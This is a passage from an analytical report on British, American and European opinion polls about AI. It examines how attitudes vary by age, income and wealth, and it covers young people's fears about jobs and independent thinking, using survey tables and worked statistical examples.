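| Would trust AI with customer service | 33 | 33 | 25 | 14 |
| Would trust AI with medical diagnosis and treatment decisions | 13 | 17 | 21 | 29 |
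| Had not knowingly used AI in the past year | 20 | 18 | 39 | 66 |

Trust in AI for medical decisions rises with every age group, the same pattern as in the Public First survey. Older people see doctors more often and may have more to gain from a faster diagnosis. A poll mostly about hospitals could accurately show optimism rising with age, while one about education could show it falling.

The ONS asked everyone its questions about work, including retired people, so the low figures for the over-70s are not a sign of confidence in AI. People under 30 were no more likely than those aged 30 to 49 to think their jobs were at risk.

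British adults have also quickly become more sceptical about AI. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The share who agreed barely changed over the whole period, from 38% to 36%, so most of the new sceptics had previously neither agreed nor disagreed. The share who saw more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. The public was therefore less sceptical when the 2025 polls were taken than when Public First ran its survey.

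### Two polls with hopeful young people

One of those older polls is the usual source for the claim that young Britons are keen on AI. Ipsos ran it between 30 May and 4 June 2025, surveying 3,727 UK adults from a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper based on the survey, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) call age the strongest predictor of people's attitudes. Among those aged 16 to 24, 16% saw AI as primarily a risk, and the share grew steadily with age to 41% among those aged 65 to 74. More than 30% of the youngest group saw AI primarily as an opportunity, compared with 15% of people over 55.

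The figure for the youngest group is uncertain. The technology news site DIGIT reports it as 24%, with 20% for people aged 25 to 34, although its figure for the 65-to-74 group matches the institute's. If 24% is correct, wariness falls slightly in the late twenties and early thirties before it rises, rather than growing steadily with age. But a 4-point difference between two groups of a few hundred people could easily be chance, and with either figure the youngest adults were far less wary than people near retirement.

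Familiarity probably accounts for part of this gap. In the same survey, 56% of workers who had never used generative AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. Using a regression, Gilbert and Zandermann also found that people who used AI weekly were 20% more likely to see it as an opportunity for society than people of similar age, income and education who used it less. The cause could run either way, since people who like AI will use it more.

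In a British survey from December 2025, YouGov found that 58% of 18-to-24-year-olds used AI frequently, compared with 19% of people aged 55 and over. As a rough calculation, if frequent use raises the chance of seeing AI as an opportunity by 20 percentage points, that 39-point difference would produce an age gap of about 8 points. The gap in the institute's poll was at least 15 points, so use could explain around half of it.

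Gilbert and Zandermann suggest that the public may become more accepting of AI as today's young optimists grow older. This assumes a cohort effect, in which people keep their attitudes as they age. The rapid change in attitudes among under-30s in Pew's surveys is a reason not to rely on that assumption.

The other favourable poll, a June 2026 survey of UK voters by the polling firm Freshwater Strategy, is more recent but less detailed. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports that 82% of voters under 35 had used AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, compared with 66% of all voters. Younger voters were also the most optimistic about AI's potential benefits, but City AM doesn't say by how much. Among all voters, 31% expected AI to have a positive effect on the UK over the next three years and 28% expected a negative one. About two-thirds thought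 AI would replace jobs faster than it created them.

### Young people and students at King's College London

The most useful British study of young people's views on work, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), surveyed them separately from the general public. In April 2026, the polling firm Opinium interviewed 2,000 members of the public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers at employers. The sample of young people is about five times as large as the 18-to-24 group in an ordinary national poll and has an unadjusted margin of error of 3 percentage points.

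| King's College London, April 2026, % | Public | Aged 16–29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI | 69 | 69 | 68 | 63 |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57 | 56 | 55 | 37 |
| AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more | 17 | 22 | 33 | 49 |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22 | 28 | 34 | 10 |
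| Likely that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in five years | 56 | 57 | 63 | 59 |
| Likely that AI will create nearly twice as many jobs as it eliminates in five years | 25 | 41 | 50 | 47 |

Young people were exactly as worried as the public about the economic impact of job losses. Students were the group most likely to expect civil unrest, but also the most likely to believe that AI would create nearly twice as many jobs as it eliminated.

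Much of this is because few students were unsure. When asked about unrest, 31% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 20% of young people and 10% of students. Excluding those answers, 32% of the public, 35% of young people and 38% of students expect unrest. The gap between students and the public falls from 12 points to 6, and the gap between young people and the public becomes small enough to be due to chance. Students are still more hopeful about new jobs. Among people who gave an opinion on whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created, 77% of the public expected far more losses, compared with 72% of young people and 63% of students.

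The comparison slightly understates the gap between young and older people, because the public sample includes young people too. They make up about a fifth of the population aged 16 and over. If 41% of them and 25% of the whole public thought a large net gain in jobs was likely, the share among people aged 30 and over must have been about 21%.

King's College London also found that students were warmer towards AI in general. Among students, 47% agreed that AI was positive for the UK, compared with 28% of the public, and 43% thought it was positive for humanity, compared with 24%. These figures do not represent the views of all young adults, because students use AI a great deal and have better job prospects than people of the same age who left education at 18. Those who left at 18 might well be gloomier.

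Students also view the country's prospects separately from their own. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that 60% expected AI to make the job market much tougher for them by the time they graduated, but 56% were excited about new job opportunities created by AI, twice the share among the public. A student could sincerely be hopeful when asked about AI and gloomy when asked about careers.

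A poll for the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, found a clearer age difference on job fears. The Independent's *Nearly two-thirds of young adults fear AI will take their jobs* compares the young adults' figure with the 51% of working adults who were anxious about AI's impact on their employment. The unions wanted ministers to act, so they had some interest in a worrying result. The question covered AI changing a job beyond recognition as well as unemployment.

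### A British poll in which the youngest are the most negative

The British result closest to Public First's comes from a mid-2026 YouGov survey, which asked adults whether they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that 42% of adults and 55% of 18-to-24-year-olds said they would. That age group was also the most likely to want to block new data centre projects. If the sample was a typical 2,000 people, chance would not easily explain the 13-point difference between the youngest adults and the whole public.

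YouGov uses opt-in panels in both Britain and the United States. Its American polls tended to find the young more hopeful, but such panels can also produce very negative young respondents. This makes it less likely that Public First's result was peculiar to one firm's sample, though both firms could share a bias.

In two separate surveys, YouGov found that 58% of British 18-to-24-year-olds use AI frequently and 55% would abolish generative AI. If neither figure changed much between the surveys, at least 13% must do both. These positions can be consistent. A student whose classmates all use chatbots may fall behind without one, and may still prefer that nobody had them. People asked about personal benefit are judging AI as it is now, with everyone else using it, while those asked YouGov's abolition question are considering its removal for everyone at once.

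The definition of AI also differs. Before asking any questions, the ONS told respondents that AI includes chatbots, voice assistants, music recommendations, face recognition on phones, self-driving vehicles and medical tools. Someone who dislikes chatbots could still expect to benefit from several of the others.

Britons have probably become even more pessimistic about AI since Public First's August fieldwork. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about AI in September. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons nevertheless used it every week.

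### What an age band can hide

The youngest group in these polls is 16 to 24, 16 to 29, 18 to 24 or under 35, depending on the pollster. These differences can reverse a finding even when nobody has made a mistake. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for the imaginary poll of 2,000 people used earlier to explain margins of error.

| Invented poll | People | Positive about AI, % | Negative about AI, % | Net score |
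|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 24 | 210 | 35 | 45 | −10 |
| Ages 25 to 34 | 340 | 50 | 32 | +18 |
| **All under 35** | **550** | **44** | **37** | **+7** |
| Ages 35 to 64 | 1,000 | 41 | 38 | +3 |
| Ages 65 and over | 450 | 38 | 36 | +2 |

Adults under 35 were the most optimistic age group about AI when counted together. However, adults under 25 were the most pessimistic when counted separately, and were the only age group with more pessimists than optimists.

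The combined score is an average weighted by the number of people in each part. If $a$ is the net score of the 18-to-24 group and $b$ that of the 25-to-34 group, the score for everyone under 35 is

$$\frac{210a + 340b}{550}$$

The 25-to-34 group is larger than the youngest group, so it can outweigh stronger feeling among the youngest. If the youngest have a net score of −10, the combined score is still positive when the 25-to-34 group is above about +6.

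This problem could affect City AM's Freshwater poll. All the optimism among under-35s could come from people aged 25 to 34, who are likely to have started a career and to find AI easy to use. The poll is therefore compatible with Public First's finding about 18-to-24-year-olds.

The ONS result is much harder to explain in this way. Its youngest band covers ages 16 to 29, and half of those fourteen years fall between 18 and 24. If each year of age has about the same number of people, the band's 47% is a simple average of the figures for 18-to-24-year-olds and for the rest of the band. If 18-to-24-year-olds were only as likely to expect a benefit as people aged 50 to 69 (28%), the figure for the rest would have to be 66%. If they matched the over-70s (16%), it would have to be 78%. Opinion is very unlikely to change that much at age 25, so 18-to-24-year-olds in Britain are almost certainly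 more hopeful than older people about personal benefit. If Public First found them the least optimistic, it must have asked about something else or reached different people.

The Gilbert and Zandermann poll grouped people aged 16 to 24 together, so the choice of age bands cannot explain why its young respondents were hopeful either. But the poll is more than a year older than Public First's survey. If young Britons soured on AI as quickly as young Americans did, a year could have been enough to change how the age groups ranked by optimism.

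Public First's own poll for Google would be the best check on the August survey. Walkden reports that it sampled 5,583 UK adults between 20 March and 2 April 2026. About 590 of them should be aged 18 to 24, which gives that group a margin of error of about 5 points after weighting, compared with 8 in an ordinary poll. Both polls use the same firm and weighting, so a difference in the age gradient would have to come from the questions, the five months between the polls or chance. If the two polls agreed, it would be much less likely that chance had put the youngest group last, but a fault in the panel would still be possible.

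### Continental Europe

British opinion on AI is closer to American opinion than to opinion in most of Europe. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of nine countries in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. With so many people undecided, small differences between age groups in willingness to give an opinion could create or hide an age gradient.

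The European evidence most often compared with the Anglo-American polls is about jobs. In March 2026 the European Commission added questions on AI to the consumer surveys that member states run to a common design. Its economics department covered the subject in April in *European Business Cycle Indicators* (2026). The March survey is almost certainly the survey of 18 member states cited in The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026), which reports that fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people.

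Politis' *AI Use Grows in Cyprus, 57% of Consumers on Board*, which covers the March survey, reports that 60% of people across the EU were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI. A level of fear described as "highest" could therefore still be fairly low. In Cyprus, 89% were not afraid. The Commission asked people about their own jobs, while the American results compared with it concern general unease and the total number of jobs, so The Next Web goes too far in describing the European picture as the same as the American one.

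The three groups with the most fear overlap. A nineteen-year-old student is young, has a low income and does not yet have a degree, so the same people could raise the figures for all three groups. Separating the effects of age, income and education would require a cross-tabulation or a regression.

A different European survey found the opposite pattern for both age and education. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, reports that roughly 38% to 47% of respondents thought AI put jobs in their field at risk. Younger people felt slightly less at risk than older people. People with higher education were among the most likely to see a threat, at 47%.

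Wording may explain some of this conflict, because fear for one's own job differs from fear for a whole field. In an EU-wide survey from 2025, 66% of people feared that AI and robots would cause job losses (Euronews, 2025), far more than could have feared for their own jobs in the Commission's survey. But wording can't fully explain the conflicting results on education. King's College London asked British workers about their own jobs and found more worry among graduates (45%) than non-graduates (34%), the opposite of the Commission's result. Graduates may be more exposed in Britain, where office work makes up a large share of employment.

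### How well age predicts an opinion

Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, argues that polling on AI relies on crude divisions, such as excited or afraid. He instead sorts people into six mindsets, which he finds predict their views better than any single demographic trait, including age and income. He uses five focus groups and a December 2025 survey of 2,911 UK adults, for which YouGov collected the data.

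The survey is less precise than its size suggests. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports a margin of error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 for a simple random sample of the same size, which implies a design effect of about 2.2. One reason is that the survey oversampled Black British and South-East Asian adults and voters in marginal seats, then weighted them back down. Its results are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 1,300 people, which is ample for describing the country but rather small for splitting six mindsets by age.

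The comparison is also somewhat circular if Stone formed the mindsets from people's answers about AI, as is usually done with such groupings. Mindsets formed that way were bound to predict other answers about AI better than age does. Age avoids this problem because it is not defined by people's opinions about AI.

Even so, age is a weak guide to what any one person thinks. In the ONS figures, fewer than half of each age group agreed that AI would benefit them, so the best guess about any one person is that they did not agree, whatever their age.

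A more sensitive measure is the share of the variation in answers that lies between age groups rather than within them. For a yes-or-no answer with a share $p$ saying yes, the total variance is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.23 here. The variance between the four age groups, allowing for their approximate sizes in the population, is about 0.014. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.014}{0.23} \approx 0.06$$

Age accounts for about 6% of the variation in answers to the question on which the ONS found a 31-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults. Gilbert and Zandermann's claim that age is the strongest of the usual demographic predictors is therefore compatible with Stone's claim that none of them predicts much. In the King's survey, 58% of male students and 38% of female students thought AI was positive for the UK. This 20-point gap was about as large as the gap between students and the public, with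 students as a whole 19 points higher.

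## Wealth, income and optimism about AI

Public First found that optimism about AI rises with wealth, and American polls support this much more consistently than they support its finding about age. However, the polls that break down results by household income don't measure wealth, which is what a household owns minus what it owes. A retired couple that lives on a small pension but owns its home outright may have a low income and considerable wealth.

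Pollsters prefer to ask about income because most people can pick the right band in a few seconds. To work out their wealth, respondents would have to value a house, a pension and any savings, then subtract their debts. British pollsters often use social grade instead, which measures neither income nor assets. "Wealth" in the Politico report could mean any of these. When a young adult lives at home, household income, like social grade, mostly reflects the parents' position, and it can drop sharply when the young adult moves out.

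### The income gap in American polls

Quinnipiac University asked 1,562 adults in April 2025 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, and repeated the question in March 2026.

| Effect of AI on daily life, % | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 to $200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More good, April 2025 | 26 | 36 | 49 | 60 |
| More harm, April 2025 | 59 | 46 | 37 | 30 |
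| More good, March 2026 | 26 | 38 | 37 | 52 |
| More harm, March 2026 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 41 |

In 2025 optimism rose with each income band. In 2026 the two middle bands were equally optimistic, but the richest households were still twice as likely as the poorest to expect more good than harm. If about an eighth of the 2026 sample had incomes over $200,000 and three-tenths had incomes under $50,000, the 26-point gap between these groups has a margin of error of about 11 points after weighting. The gap is still 26 points when people who gave no opinion are excluded.

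The net score of the poorest households barely changed over the year, from −33 in 2025 to −34 in 2026. The largest change was among households with $100,000 to $200,000, whose net score fell from +12 to −18, too large a drop to be chance. The score for the richest households fell from +30 to +11, which could be chance because there are so few of them. Since national opinion hardly changed between March and September, the March figures are probably still a fair guide.

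Income made much less difference to some of the other answers in March 2026:

| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, % | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 to $200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm in health care | 34 | 47 | 46 | 66 |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 29 | 35 | 36 | 52 |
| AI will do more good than harm in education | 26 | 31 | 24 | 34 |
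| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 79 | 84 | 83 | 76 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 72 | 76 | 71 | 63 |

Rich Americans are nearly as concerned about AI as poor ones, and most of them also expect it to reduce job opportunities. Rich Americans differ mainly in also expecting to benefit from AI, for example through better medical care.

Two other polls found the same pattern with a more general question. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file. In households with incomes of $100,000 or more, 54% had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. The 43% includes those higher-income voters. If four in ten voters live in such households, about 36% of the others had a favourable opinion, and the gap is 18 points rather than 11.

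Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, found that 49% of registered voters had a favourable view of AI in December 2025. College graduates, white-collar workers and people with household incomes above $100,000 were more favourable than others. The poll was conducted for the progressive research project Navigator using an opt-in panel. Younger respondents were more positive than older ones, as in YouGov's American polls. The age pattern in American surveys seems to depend partly on how pollsters recruit respondents, but the income pattern appears in telephone, voter-file and opt-in samples.

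### Why better-off people might expect more from AI

The simplest explanation is that richer people use AI more and like what they use. In the April 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 35% of people in households earning over $200,000 used AI tools very often and 14% never did. In households earning under $50,000, 10% used them very often and 42% never did. Opinions differed even more by how often people used AI. Among people who used it very often, 74% expected it to do more good than harm in their lives, compared with 50% of those who used it sometimes, 28% who used it rarely and 20% who never did.

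These figures allow a rough estimate of how much use could explain. Suppose that people who use AI equally often hold the same views whatever their income. The expected share of optimists in the poorest band is then

$$0.10 \times 74 + 0.20 \times 50 + 0.28 \times 28 + 0.42 \times 20 \approx 34$$

and the same sum for the richest band gives 50. The actual figures were 26 and 60. Differences in use could therefore account for 16 points of the 34-point gap, or about half. The true contribution is probably smaller, because people who already like AI use it more, and because frequent users are richer and may be hopeful for other reasons.

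What people use AI for may matter as well as how often they use it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which compares chatbot use among 632 people over two weeks, reports that people with household incomes over $100,000 used chatbots only 7.8% more than those under $50,000. But they used them to write messages on 2.78 days compared with 1.87, or 48.5% more. The small gap in overall use does not conflict much with Quinnipiac's results, because the big jump in frequent use there came above $200,000, and only 15% of those between $100,000 and $200,000 used AI very often.

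AI use is also associated with optimism among people of similar age and income. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) includes a regression on a Pew survey of American adults from August 2024. People who used generative AI expected AI to have a better effect on the country over twenty years than non-users did, with age, income, education and several other traits held constant. The regression did not apply Pew's survey weights, and it can't show whether use leads to optimism or optimism leads to use. Use can't fully explain optimism, since young adults use AI a great deal and are now among the most pessimistic Americans in several polls.

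Another explanation is that richer people have jobs in which AI is useful. In March 2026, 11% of workers in the poorest households used AI to do their jobs, compared with 27% and 41% in the two middle groups and 62% in the richest. The share was 49% among white-collar workers and 18% among blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, by 43% to 32%, although that gap had narrowed from 23 points to 11 in a year.

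But in the same Quinnipiac poll, 32% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. A tool that drafts contracts saves a lawyer time, but it may also mean that the firm needs fewer lawyers. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. About two-thirds expected AI to reduce employment, and they were only slightly less pessimistic about high-skilled workers than about low-skilled ones. If office workers are more hopeful about AI because of their jobs, the reason is more likely to be the help they get from it now than confidence about the future.

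Richer people may also gain from AI as investors. When AI companies rise in value, the gains go to people who own their shares, directly or through a pension, and in the United States the richest households own most shares. This could explain the jump in optimism above $200,000, but so could the jump in AI use. None of these polls asked about shares. A good test would compare shareholders with people on the same income who own none. Older people have also had longer to build up investments. If shares were the main influence on opinion, older Americans should have been more hopeful than younger ones in Quinnipiac's polls, but they were not.

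The last of the usual explanations is that people with savings can better absorb the loss of a job. Quinnipiac's results give it weak support. In the three lower income bands, 30% to 32% of workers were at least somewhat concerned about their jobs becoming obsolete, compared with 21% in the richest band. The share who were *very* concerned fell from 14% in the poorest households to 12%, 8% and 6%. The poorest workers were the least likely to use AI at work and the most likely to be very worried about it, which makes sense if losing a job would hurt them more. But the poll included only 800 workers, so the 8-point difference between the richest and poorest could be due to chance. The European Commission's survey also found more fear for jobs among poorer people, but neither survey separated the chance of losing a job from how much losing it would hurt. Asking how many months a household could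 pay its bills without a wage would help separate the two.

AI optimism may partly reflect a general faith in progress. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The best predictor of whether people judged AI good for humanity was whether they thought science and technology made the world better. That belief was among the leading predictors in every country. Economic and educational advantages were less reliable predictors, and helped to separate AI's supporters from its critics only among people with certain combinations of values. The income gradient in American polls may therefore not appear everywhere. Stone's British study similarly found people's mindsets more informative than their incomes.

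### Are age and wealth one pattern or two?

Older people tend to be wealthier, because they have had longer to save, pay off a mortgage and inherit. If wealth makes people optimistic about AI, older people will be more optimistic on average even if age itself has no effect.

Suppose that 30% of people without wealth are optimistic about AI and 50% of people with it, whatever their age. Suppose also that 10% of the young and 50% of the old are wealthy. The share of optimists among the young is then

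$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 50 = 32$$

and among the old it is

$$0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 50 = 40$$

In this example, young people are no more pessimistic about AI than older people with the same amount of money. A pollster would still find an 8-point age gap and might well write a headline about pessimistic youth.

The same age gap could arise if only age mattered, with 32% of the young and 40% of the old optimistic at every level of wealth. A cross-tabulation would show the difference:

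| Optimistic in the invented example, % | Young, not wealthy | Young, wealthy | Old, not wealthy | Old, wealthy | All young | All old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wealth matters | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 32 | 40 |
| Only age matters | 32 | 32 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 40 |

If only wealth affects optimism, the age gap in optimism equals the gap between rich and poor (the wealth gap) multiplied by the difference between the shares of old and young people who are wealthy, here 20 × 0.4 = 8. The age gap is therefore smaller than the wealth gap unless all old people and no young people are wealthy. If Public First's tables show an age gap as large as the wealth gap, wealth can't be the whole explanation.

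The same reasoning shows that age alone doesn't explain the American income gap. If only generation mattered, the figure for each income band would be an average of the figures for the generations in it. In April 2025, the share expecting more good than harm ranged from 23% in the oldest generation to 47% in the youngest, so no mix of generations could produce the 60% that Quinnipiac found in the richest households. In March 2026, the generations ranged from 22% to 40%, and the richest households were at 52%.

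In 2025, optimism rose with income and fell with age. Many retired people have low incomes, so the poorest band probably included many pessimistic pensioners, which would have exaggerated the income gradient. Some of those pensioners will have owned valuable houses, so Quinnipiac's income bands can't show whether wealthy old people are more hopeful than poor ones, which is what matters most for the overlap.

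An ordinary poll has too few young people to fill in the whole cross-tabulation. In the example, only 21 of the 210 young people would be wealthy. It would be better to compare the other 189 with older people who also have no wealth. If there are 225 of those, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points after weighting, which is small enough to detect a large effect of age but not the 8-point effect in the example.

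A regression uses the whole sample at once. In its simplest form it estimates

$$\text{optimism} = a + b \times \text{old} + c \times \text{wealthy}$$

where "old" and "wealthy" are each 1 for people who fit the description and 0 for everyone else. If only wealth matters, the regression gives $b = 0$ and $c = 20$. Without the wealth term, $b$ would be 8, and the analyst would credit age with an effect that belongs to wealth. Using income instead of wealth would probably solve only part of the problem, because income misses the houses and savings of retired people. A fuller model would also include sex, since Russell and colleagues found that 57% of men and 41% of women had a favourable view of AI, and a term that lets wealth matter more at some ages than others.

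The most relevant recent regression covers attitudes to regulation rather than optimism. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including Britain and the United States, in December 2025. Support for regulating AI increased with age and with income, each independently of the other. Their model also controlled for how risky people thought AI was, so these results exclude any effect that age or income has through perceived risk.

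Support for regulation also isn't the same as pessimism, since well-off people may want rules for AI and still expect to do well from it. In a separate experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, respondents chose between pairs of proposed rules, and most preferred safety to innovation. People with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than everyone else.

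Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) came closer to measuring optimism in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, which reports an American survey of 1,330 adults from May 2024. They examined age, income and other traits together with experience of ChatGPT and trust in science. They identify experience, beliefs about science and innovation, and gender as key to people's concerns, and describe earlier findings on income as inconsistent. Their survey predates the sharp rise in concern among young Americans, so it is weak evidence about the effect of age in 2026.

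Evidence from Japan suggests that income can matter even where age does not. *GAAIS-J*, a study of attitudes to generative AI, reports that positive attitudes have a correlation of 0.188 with income and −0.012 with age. Because age is almost unrelated to these attitudes, holding it constant would barely change the income result. The relationship with income is modest and corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in people's rankings.

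Studying students is another way to separate the effects of age and wealth, because most students are close in age. *AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students* reports that students from high-income families had more positive attitudes toward AI. The difference by family income was about as large as the difference between male and female students. Older people being richer can't explain the income difference, although the students' money was largely their parents'.

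Together with Quinnipiac's figures, these studies make it likely that income is linked to AI optimism independently of age. They are weaker evidence on whether age is linked to optimism independently of wealth, because none of them measured wealth. In Britain, housing would be a practical proxy. If Public First recorded whether respondents owned their homes outright, had a mortgage or rented, it could compare renters of different ages. Property wealth could not easily explain a gap in optimism between young and old renters.

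## What young people say worries them

The two worries in the Politico report, about independent thinking and career prospects, come from one small subgroup of a general poll. Surveys that sample only young people are more precise and have room for more detailed questions. But because they include nobody older, they can show that a worry is common among young people, but not that it is more common among them than among other people.

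The most detailed recent example is Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), which surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in late February and early March. Gallup recruited respondents through its probability panel, reaching the 695 aged 14 to 18 through parents who were members. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI made them feel each of five emotions.

| AI makes me feel, % agreeing | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
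|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not asked | 49 | 69 | 28 |
| Anxious | About the same | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |

The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.6 points after weighting. If the 2025 sample was about as large, the changes in anger, excitement and hope are all too big to be chance. One of the survey's sponsors, GSV Ventures, invests in education companies and would presumably have preferred more positive results.

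Young people also became less convinced that AI is useful. The share who agreed that AI could help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%, and the share who thought it could help them finish work faster fell from 66% to 56%. But the share who expected AI to hurt their critical thinking, 42%, did not change significantly from the year before. Young people already had this worry in 2025, when they were much more excited about AI, so it can't by itself explain why their excitement fell.

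### Jobs: expected harm and experienced harm

In November 2025 the Harvard Institute of Politics asked 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 how much of a threat AI was to their job prospects. The *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) reports that 59% saw AI as a threat (26% major, 33% minor), compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. Counting only major threats, AI was just 4 points ahead of outsourcing.

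A second question, which did not mention threats, was whether AI would create more opportunities for respondents or take opportunities away. Among young people, 44% expected to lose opportunities, 14% expected to gain them, 17% expected no change and 23% didn't know. The net score, which is the share expecting gains minus the share expecting losses, was −31 both for college graduates and for people without a degree who are not in college. Graduates were more likely to expect AI to affect them in either direction, with 49% expecting to lose opportunities and 18% expecting to gain them, compared with 42% and 11% of the others. The net score differed more by sex, at −36 among young women and −25 among young men.

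Few young people report having lost a job to AI. The polling firm Generation Lab ran an Axios survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 from 29 July to 4 August (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). In it, 3% said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI. Another 24% knew someone who had, and 61% knew nobody who had.

The 24% sounds like evidence of widespread replacement, but a low rate of job loss can produce it. Suppose that a share $q$ of people have lost a job to AI, and that each respondent would hear about it if any of $k$ friends and relatives had. If these losses are independent of each other, the chance of knowing at least one such person is

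$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 3%, nine friends and relatives are enough to make this 24%. If $q$ is 1%, it takes 27, which is still not many.

The 3% is uncertain. It represents about 32 people, so careless answers could account for a good part of it. Respondents may also be wrong about the cause, since workers who lose a job seldom see how their employer made the decision. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Axios that AI is a big disruptor and that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". Talev notes that research suggests AI causes a smaller share of job losses than young people believe.

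Counts of lost jobs leave out young people who never got a first one. In the same survey, 35% thought finding a job would be very difficult if they were looking today, and another 43% somewhat difficult. They were not asked why, so employment data are a better guide to how much of the difficulty comes from AI.

Students worry more about first jobs than workers do. In a May 2026 poll for the business news channel CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 65% of students and 53% of workers thought AI was taking away entry-level opportunities. 56% of students and 39% of workers said AI had made them more pessimistic about the job market. SurveyMonkey also describes two-thirds of students as pessimistic about the job market, but about half of those students rated it "fair", which is a fairly mild complaint, and the rest rated it "poor".

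SurveyMonkey found that 10% of students had already changed their field of study because of AI and 29% were considering it. The combined 39% is close to the 42% of bachelor's students who had reconsidered their major because of AI in an earlier Gallup study, mentioned in Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*. Pan (2026), in *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds*, describes these students as having given the change at least a fair amount of thought. The share of students who have switched fields because of AI is roughly three times the share of young adults in the Axios survey who have lost a job to it. If the fear is exaggerated, some of these students will have given up a good choice of subject unnecessarily.

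Fear about jobs may also be part of a wider gloom. In the Axios survey, 48% rated the national economy as poor and 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, petrol or utilities. Only 13% of Harvard's respondents thought the country was heading in the right direction. Gloom might lead people to answer negatively about almost anything, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Annenberg's under-30s were more positive than negative about AI in medical research.

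### Young people in Britain

Public First also polled young people about AI and work in 2025, for The King's Trust. According to Walkden, the firm interviewed 2,005 people aged 16 to 25 between 2 May and 1 June. Public First asked them how they used and understood AI, how they expected it to affect jobs, which skills would matter and who should prepare them. The research focused on those not in education, employment or training (NEET).

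Roughly one in eight young people in Britain is NEET (not in education, employment or training), so an ordinary national poll with 210 people aged 18 to 24 would include about 26 of them, too few to measure their views with any precision. A figure of 50% among those 26 would have a margin of error of 19 points. A sample of 2,005 young people should include about 250, which reduces the margin to about 6 points before weighting.

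In its *Gen(eration) AI Report*, the charity YouthLink Scotland combined the poll with economic modelling. The report estimates that AI could add up to £16 billion to the UK economy by making young people's jobs more productive, but could reduce output by £12 billion through the jobs it displaces. The gain would not necessarily go to the people who lost their jobs, so a young person could accept both estimates and still be worried.

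A later YouGov survey for The King's Trust allows a better comparison of AI with young people's other worries. YouthLink Scotland's *50 Life Changing Years* reports that 59% of 4,097 people aged 16 to 25 were worried about AI's impact on their future job security. This was "a rise of 10%" in a year, which presumably means 10 percentage points. More (74%) worried there would not be enough jobs for people like them, and 73% were anxious about their careers because of the economy. Worry about AI is therefore common among young Britons, but less common than worry about the job market in general.

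Half of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET) did not feel confident of getting the job they wanted, compared with 33% of those in work or education, and 48% were not confident of finding a stable job, compared with 29%. These questions did not mention AI, and many of the people with the lowest expectations may have reasons unconnected with it, such as poor health or few qualifications.

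### Independent thinking

The share of young people who worry that AI will harm their thinking varies a lot between surveys, and much of the variation comes from how the questions are worded. Gallup asked whether AI would help or hurt "aspects of your lives", with "neither" as an option. For critical thinking, 42% chose "hurt". For coming up with new ideas, 38% expected harm and 31% expected help, down from 42% expecting help in 2025.

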